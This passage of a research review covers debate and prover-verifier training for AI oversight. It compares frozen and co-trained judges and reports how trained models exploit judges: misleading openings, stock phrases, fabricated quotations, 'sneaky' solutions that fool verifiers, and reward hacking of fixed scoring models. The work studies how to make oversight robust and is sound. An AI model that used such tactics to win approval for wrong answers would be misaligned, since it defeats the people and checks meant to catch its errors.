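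The experiments also differed in how much the models had left to learn. Kenton and colleagues' model could still improve at both solving and criticising when training began. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helped where the critic was a better classifier than the judge. A critic has little to add except pressure if the judge can already recognise nearly all wrong solutions, as the stronger judge in the Qwen experiment could.

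The studies disagree most directly on whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. Best-of-N results suggested otherwise, but best-of-N is a much weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning. It can only select from what the original model already writes, separately for each question, whereas reinforcement learning can turn a rare trick into a habit that the model uses on every question. An untrained critic may therefore be enough against solutions picked from 50 ordinary attempts but fail against a proposer trained to get past it. Arcadia Alignment's researchers say that their proposer may not have been under enough pressure to show the value of a stronger critic.

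None of the 2026 experiments tuned its judge, so they do not show whether fine-tuning would have prevented the hacking. Outside debate, fine-tuning more than doubled the agreement between the largest judge that Liu and colleagues trained and their gold-standard judge, yet models still learned to exploit the tuned judge. Arnesen and colleagues' tuned debate judge held up better, but it faced 8-billion-parameter debaters that had only two rounds of preference training. Researchers could settle the question by repeating the mathematics experiments with a tuned judge and an untuned one from the same base model.

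### How a few wrong verdicts can cause many wrong answers

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) presents a theoretical result on how many wrong answers debaters give while they learn from the verdicts of a judge that is almost always reliable.

In each round of the model, a question arrives, the proposer gives one of two answers, both debaters present arguments, and the judge announces which answer the arguments support. The debaters never see the correct answer. They know a set of possible judges, but not which one they are facing. Every judge in the set leads to the truth under best play. Let d be the smallest upper limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee when every verdict is faithful to the judge they are facing.

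Now suppose that up to k verdicts are corrupted. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there are cases where any learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to kd. They also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average.

In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels add about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. With d = 10 and 100 corrupted verdicts in 10,000 rounds, if we ignore constant factors, the ordinary learner's error rate is not far above the 1% corruption rate, while the debaters' could be around 10%.

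A simpler example in the paper shows how verdicts lose their value. Every question has the same answer, either yes or no. Each debater can choose between two arguments, so there are four possible exchanges. Three lead the judge to the right answer and one leads it to the wrong answer, but which one misleads the judge changes unpredictably from question to question. A faithful verdict is therefore right with probability 3/4, and debaters can learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average.

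Suppose that an adversary forces the wrong verdict in a random third of the first 3k rounds, about k in all. The probability of a right verdict falls to

2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2,

so the verdicts carry no information. The debaters can only guess, and they get about 1.5k answers wrong because of k corrupted verdicts.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that the debaters cooperate to learn the truth instead of competing, that verdicts are yes or no, and that the questions and corrupted rounds can be the worst possible. Competing does not necessarily help. In another of the paper's examples, competing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating ones make at most one mistake.

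The theorem does not predict what happens when language models train on a fixed collection of problems and each reward is the average of eight verdicts, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Their proposer became better at solving the problems than its judge was. The theorem does show that a judge with a 1% error rate will not necessarily produce a model with an error rate near 1%. A frozen language model's errors also tend to follow patterns that debaters can learn. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues in which such systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win. A jury of different judges may reduce this risk.

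## Training the judge and the debaters together

As debaters learn from a judge's verdicts, their debates change, and patterns that once indicated the correct answer may stop doing so. In co-training, researchers also train the judge on the new debates.

Suppose a stock phrase appears in 80% of honest speeches, meaning those that defend the correct answer, and in 40% of dishonest ones. The phrase favours honesty two to one. A judge that reads one speech and has nothing else to go on should give these probabilities that the speech is honest:

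- with the phrase, 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 67%
- without it, 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%

The phrase raises the judge's confidence that a speech is honest by 42 points, whichever answer the speech defends, so debaters on both sides learn to use it. Once it appears in 95% of both honest and dishonest speeches, it no longer helps distinguish them. A frozen judge still assigns a 67% chance of honesty to speeches with the phrase and 25% to speeches without it.

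The damage is smaller when the judge reads a speech from each side, because a phrase that both sides use favors neither. At the start, only the honest side uses the phrase in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of debates, and only the dishonest side uses it in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. A judge that follows the phrase in these debates and guesses in the other 44% is right 70% of the time. After training, each side is the only one to use the phrase in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of debates, and accuracy falls to 50%. When only one side uses the phrase, the frozen judge still gives six-to-one odds, or an 86% probability, that this side is honest, but it is right only half the time.

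Retraining the judge on labelled examples of the new debates brings its estimate to 50% and removes the reward for the phrase. It does not restore the accuracy the phrase used to provide, so the judge has to find another cue. A second phrase might appear in 30% of honest speeches and 15% of dishonest ones, also a ratio of two to one. If the judge learns to rely on that phrase, the debaters can learn to use it too.

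Training the judge and the debaters together can work if the debaters run out of cues that a dishonest speech can copy, leaving the judge to rely on evidence such as a verified quotation that contradicts the wrong answer. But the judge can also return to cues it had stopped using. Once a phrase no longer sways the judge, dishonest debaters may drop it sooner than honest ones. The phrase would then be more common in honest speeches, and a judge trained only on the latest debates may learn to rely on it again.

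### The Anthropic experiment of 2023

Radhakrishnan's 2023 work at Anthropic remains the main test of co-training in debates with assigned answers. It followed a plan made with researchers at New York University, in which two debaters would argue over a question with two possible answers, with no set structure. The debaters would learn what convinces the judge while the judge learned which debating habits lead it to correct verdicts. The judge would read the whole exchange, not a single disputed point, and would train on questions with gold labels. A debate could end undecided, so a dishonest debater could not win just because neither side had made a complete case.

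The experiment simplified this plan. The judge always had to choose, and each debater wrote one opening argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. All the models started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, which Anthropic has since replaced. The questions came from QuALITY, with the answer choices reduced from four to two, and the judge could not see the stories the questions were about.

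Training repeated these steps:

1. The program picked one of 1,586 training questions at random.
2. The debater model wrote one argument for each answer.
3. The judge read both arguments and gave a score to the letter A and a score to the letter B.
4. The argument for A received A's score minus B's as its reward, and the argument for B received the opposite. Reinforcement learning then updated the debater.
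5. On a random share of the debates, supervised learning trained the judge to output the correct letter. A blind judge trained on the same questions without the arguments.

The scores are logits, so the difference between them is the natural logarithm of the judge's odds. If the judge gives A a probability of 80%, A's reward is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and its opponent's is −1.39. At 99% the rewards are 4.60 and −4.60. A reward equal to the probability would have grown by only 0.19 between those two cases, so this design is more sensitive to overconfidence in the judge. At first the debaters also received a reward from a preference model, which scores general text quality, but later runs gave similar results without it.

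Radhakrishnan tested the models on 500 other questions.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge memorised answers to the training questions and gained nothing on new ones. The other judge's improvement of 4.6 points therefore did not come from learning what correct answers tend to look like. That improvement is more than twice the standard error for 500 questions, which is about 1.9 points.

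However, Radhakrishnan chose the 500 questions at random, apparently without keeping questions about the same story together in either the training set or the test set. The judge may therefore have been trained on arguments about stories that also appeared in the test. The blind judge does not control for this, because it was never given any arguments about the stories.

The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training and rose further with best-of-N sampling. Radhakrishnan had hoped that judge accuracy would rise with the debaters' strength, especially for the most trained judge, but found no strong effect. When one debater was stronger than the other, accuracy depended heavily on which one argued for the correct answer. Such mismatches affected the final judge noticeably less than the earlier ones.

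In early runs with a fixed judge, the debater learned to open its arguments for wrong answers by conceding that the correct answer looked right at first glance, then claiming that a closer reading of the passage supported its own. The judge's verdicts strongly favoured this opening. Radhakrishnan reports that training the judge in parallel solved the problem, but gives no figures. Fifty steps is also a short run, and Radhakrishnan expected that longer runs would need monitoring for judge hacking.

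### Telling a better judge from better debaters

Accuracy can rise during co-training because the judge gets better at reading debates or because the debaters give it better evidence. Radhakrishnan averaged the accuracy of each version of the judge over debates by many versions of the debater. If all three judges read the same debates, the rise in the table reflects a change in the judge. But an average can't show whether the final judge is better with every debater or mainly with those it trained on. The judge and the debater also changed in the same run, so nobody knows whether the judge would have learned just as much from debates by the original debater.

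To answer these questions, researchers can test several judge checkpoints on debates from several debater checkpoints. They can also add a control judge, trained for just as long but only on debates by the original debater. Each debate should be between two copies of the same checkpoint. The figures below are invented.

| Judge | Original debater | Final debater |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 70% |
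| Trained on the original debater only | 77% | 73% |
| Co-trained | 76% | 78% |

Researchers who tested each judge only with the debater from the same point in training would see accuracy rise from 73% to 78%. The full grid shows that the old judge's accuracy fell by 3 points with the final debater, so the debater had partly learned to fool it. The same speeches made the co-trained judge 2 points more accurate, so they also contained better evidence, which only that judge had learned to use. With the final debater, the co-trained judge is 5 points more accurate than the control, which is the benefit of training on changing debates. With only 500 questions, the differences of 1 to 3 points could easily be due to chance, so a real grid would need more questions.

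Kenton and colleagues used a grid of this kind in 2026 to track a proposer and a critic trained with a frozen judge. They matched each checkpoint against opponents from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies. Because they compared only neighbouring checkpoints, they would have missed a late critic that could no longer beat a much earlier proposer. When the judge is trained too, the grid needs a third dimension for the judge's checkpoints.

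### Retraining a verifier between rounds

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment at OpenAI. A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored the solutions. The prover was instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles it earned reward when the verifier scored its solution highly, but the solution had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. The verifier read one solution at a time and no opponent replied, so the set-up is closer to consultancy than to debate.

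In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using labelled solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained against that verifier, which stayed fixed for the rest of the round. Both models restarted from their original weights each round, so any change in the verifier between rounds came from its training data.

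To calculate the reward, the researchers subtracted the average score of a batch of solutions from each score. Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions that score 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the differences are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first solution is wrong and the second correct, they earn −1.5 and 0.5. The other two scored below average, so each earns −1 whether or not it is correct. A sneaky prover would earn 1.5 and −0.5 for the first two. Unlike rewarding the debaters in Radhakrishnan's experiment, rewarding these provers required gold labels.

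Kirchner and colleagues then trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifier from each round. The attacks took longer to succeed against later verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, after the first round no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round.

The researchers also found direct evidence of a misleading cue. They trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones, and measured how often it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one. By the end of the first round, it almost always did. Such a small model can detect little beyond surface style, so the verifier could have learned to separate correct from wrong solutions the same way. By the last round, the small model ranked the helpful solution higher only about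 half the time, no better than guessing, so the verifier had to rely on something else.

The verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool under a different reward, which gave a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't fit the prover's role. The two kinds of solution stayed easy to tell apart. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly settled into separate styles, so the verifier learned little about correctness from its new training data. Retraining therefore helps only if the debates used for it contain wrong arguments that look right.

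Training was unstable and the solutions were poor when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. The researchers could not rule out that badly chosen training settings caused either result.

People given 45 seconds per solution found the final helpful prover's solutions about as easy to check as the original model's, although the final prover solved more problems. But a pilot study that the researchers consider flawed found that the sneaky prover's mistakes that still got past the verifier had become harder for people to spot.

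One variant is closer to debate because the prover's reward needed no labels. The prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. The researchers ran each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, then added solutions from throughout the round to the verifier's training data. In later rounds, the prover's accuracy generally took longer to fall that far, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

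### What the prover loses

Training a model to satisfy a checker can make it less accurate than training it only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee found a larger loss with a similar method in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Their prover solved 22.3% of test problems, compared with 57.0% for a model trained on correctness and 9.6% for the untrained model. They used Llama 2 7B, an old and weak model, and suspect that the lack of private reasoning before it wrote its proof also lowered its score.

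To address this, Kim and Lee gave the two jobs to separate models. One solves the problem and stays fixed, while the other rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, with a penalty for changing the answer. This kept accuracy at 56.9%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

When debaters are assigned their answers, choosing an answer is already separate from defending it. The loss is more relevant when a proposer chooses its own answer, because an answer that is easy to defend may earn more reward than a correct one.

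### Updating the scoring model at every step

Outside debate, *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed scoring model with one updated throughout training. The scoring model read a mathematics problem, its reference answer and a solution, and estimated whether the solution was correct. The table gives the average accuracy of two small models on five sets of problems after training with different rewards.

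| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed scoring model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Updated scoring model | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Answer-checking program | 57.5% | 42.2% |

With the fixed scoring model, Qwen's reward jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps while its accuracy collapsed. With the updated model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

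The updates made the scoring model much harder to exploit, but its accuracy on a separate, fixed set of solutions hardly changed. It was 89.4% before this training and stayed around 89.7% throughout.

The way Hong and colleagues built the new examples may explain part of their success. At each step, the answer-checking program picked a correct solution from the model's latest outputs. A language model then rewrote it to reach a wrong answer, and the scoring model learned to rank the original higher. The two solutions shared most of their wording, so style did little to distinguish them. In a test, the program rejected 37% of correct solutions, usually because of their format, but 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, so it was a good source of positive examples.

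The method needs reference answers for both the scoring model and the program. Where those exist, researchers could reward the model with the program alone and lose only half a percentage point. The experiment is good evidence that updating can prevent reward hacking, but not that it can do so where nobody knows the answers.

### A debate in which neither side learned

Training both the judge and the debaters does not guarantee that either improves. In debates that Guan and Hou presented at an AAAI symposium in 2026, an estimator judged a prover's claims. The estimator trained after every batch of debates, using only the most recent debates. The prover trained after every fifth batch, so it received about 20 updates in 100 rounds.

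Training removed some of the estimator's worst Brier scores but brought no steady improvement. Some of the best scores in the untrained comparison were false, because the program recorded a perfect score of zero when the estimator failed to give a valid probability. The prover's reward stayed mostly negative, and its outputs stayed close to the original model's. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger run took four days for 120 rounds.

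Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not translate into something models can learn by gradual updates. They also say that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but this is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. They acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have given similar results. The estimator therefore failed to learn from a nearly constant prover, not an improving one, probably because of the noisy labels and incoherent claims. This makes the study weak evidence against co-training.

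Their advice for later attempts is to do things in order:

1. Check that the labels are consistent.
2. Collect coherent claims.
3. Train the estimator alone until it improves on new claims.
4. Train the prover against the frozen estimator.
5. Only then alternate, with many estimator updates for each prover update and tighter limits on how far the prover can move.

### How often to update, and on what

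The experiments differ in when they updated the judge, or the model in its place, and in what it learned from.

| Experiment | When it was updated | Weights at each update | Older outputs in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan, 2023 | On a share of debates during the run | Carried over | None described |
| Kirchner and colleagues, 2024 | Between rounds | Reset to the original | Yes, earlier rounds in equal shares |
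| Hong and colleagues, 2025 | Every step | Carried over | No |
| Kim and Lee, 2026 | Between rounds | Reset to the original | Yes, each round weighted twice as much as the one before |
| Guan and Hou, 2026 | Every batch | Carried over | No |

Updating the judge frequently fixes a weakness before the debaters learn to exploit it routinely. But the same speech may then earn 0.8 in one step and 0.5 in the next, so the debaters are learning from a changing reward and researchers cannot compare rewards over time. Keeping a frozen copy of the original judge, and having it score a sample of debates throughout training, provides a constant measure. Updating the judge only between rounds keeps rewards comparable for longer, but gives the debaters time to exploit it. In their main runs, Kirchner and colleagues ended a round only when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the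 helpful prover's correct ones, which they needed gold labels to determine.

Old debates stop the judge from forgetting tricks it has already learned to resist, but they also keep outdated cues alive. Suppose that half the training data comes from before the debaters adopted the stock phrase and half from after. The phrase then appears in 87.5% of honest speeches and 67.5% of dishonest ones, and the judge learns to give a speech with the phrase a probability of

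0.875/(0.875 + 0.675) = 56%.

The right figure for the current debaters is 50%. Giving the newest debates more weight reduces this error. With five rounds of data, equal shares would give the newest round 20% of the weight, while Kim and Lee's method, which doubles the weight with each round, gives it 16/31, or 52%. This takes little compute if the old outputs are stored, because the older models do not have to generate them again.

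When the debaters change, researchers can run new debates on the same questions and reuse the gold labels. They can't reuse human verdicts this way, because each verdict applies to one particular debate, so people have to judge the new ones. Collecting 500 new verdicts for each of ten judge updates would take about 770 hours at the speed of Khan and colleagues' annotators.

If the judge and the debaters train on the same questions, the judge may memorise the answers. The correct side would then win on those questions whatever either debater wrote, and the debaters would learn nothing from the verdicts. Radhakrishnan's loop rewarded the debater on the same questions that trained the judge, and the blind judge showed that a judge could memorise them. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this by training the verifier on half of their problems and the prover on the other half, and Kim and Lee did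 the same.

### Whether updating can keep up with stronger models

All the experiments that successfully updated the judge used correct answers. Irving and colleagues had objected to co-training in 2018 for this reason, and Google DeepMind's 2026 paper makes a related argument. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than updating the reward model to prevent reward hacking as models become more capable. In debate, the critic is the same model as the proposer, so whatever makes the proposer better at hiding an error should also make the critic better at finding it. Updating the reward model depends on an outside supervisor recognising each new trick and labelling it correctly, which becomes harder as the models' abilities surpass the supervisor's.

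This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, because Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen in every debate they trained. Their results also depended on limiting critique length, whereas an updated judge might have learned that long critiques are no more likely to be right. In the runs with a weakened judge, critics routinely made up quotations from the solutions they were attacking. A judge trained on some of those debates with gold labels could learn to check quotations against the solution, which it could already see.

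When the judge is trained on human verdicts, each update increases the debaters' reward for arguments that mislead people. Label quality therefore matters more in co-training than in a single round of tuning, because co-training pushes the debaters toward arguments that exploit errors in the labels.

Researchers could combine the two by updating the judge on questions with known answers and relying on the debaters to expose errors on the rest. Recent work has hardly explored this. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reviewed studies of debate training, all of which used a fixed judge, and described preventing exploitation of that judge as an open challenge. Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Lechner and colleagues observe that earlier analyses mostly studied debate as a game before a known judge and ignored how the debaters learn. Their own model includes the debaters' learning but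 keeps the judge fixed.

### Freezing the judge before a new task

Radhakrishnan's plan for questions without known answers is to co-train the judge and debaters on several labelled tasks, then freeze the judge while a debater trains on a new task. That debater would probably start from a separate set of weights. The judge's verdicts on the new task may be poor at first, because the debater has not yet learned to argue about it well. If the plan works, the verdicts will improve as the debater does.

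The plan relies on the judge learning something that applies beyond its training tasks. A judge trained on debates about stories might learn to check whether a verified quotation supports the claim made about it. A debate about mathematics may have nothing to quote, and the debater could discover that the judge favours confident-looking notation, a cue absent from the story debates. The judge can no longer be corrected by then, so the stock phrase problem returns in full.

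Researchers could use attacks like those of Kirchner and colleagues to decide when to freeze a judge. They would train fresh debaters solely to win with wrong answers and count the training steps needed to succeed. If the count is still rising from one update to the next, further co-training is probably worthwhile. If debaters succeed in 2,000 steps and the planned run on the new task lasts 10,000, the judge isn't ready. The attacks should include tasks the judge has not trained on, since resistance may not carry over between tasks.

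With five labelled tasks, researchers could co-train the judge and debaters on four, freeze the judge and use the fifth as the new task, then repeat this with each task left out in turn. Comparing the frozen judges with a judge tuned once on the first debates would show whether co-training had added any resistance that lasts after freezing. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on varied problems would help a verifier cope with new areas, but they could not test this because they used a single set of school mathematics problems.
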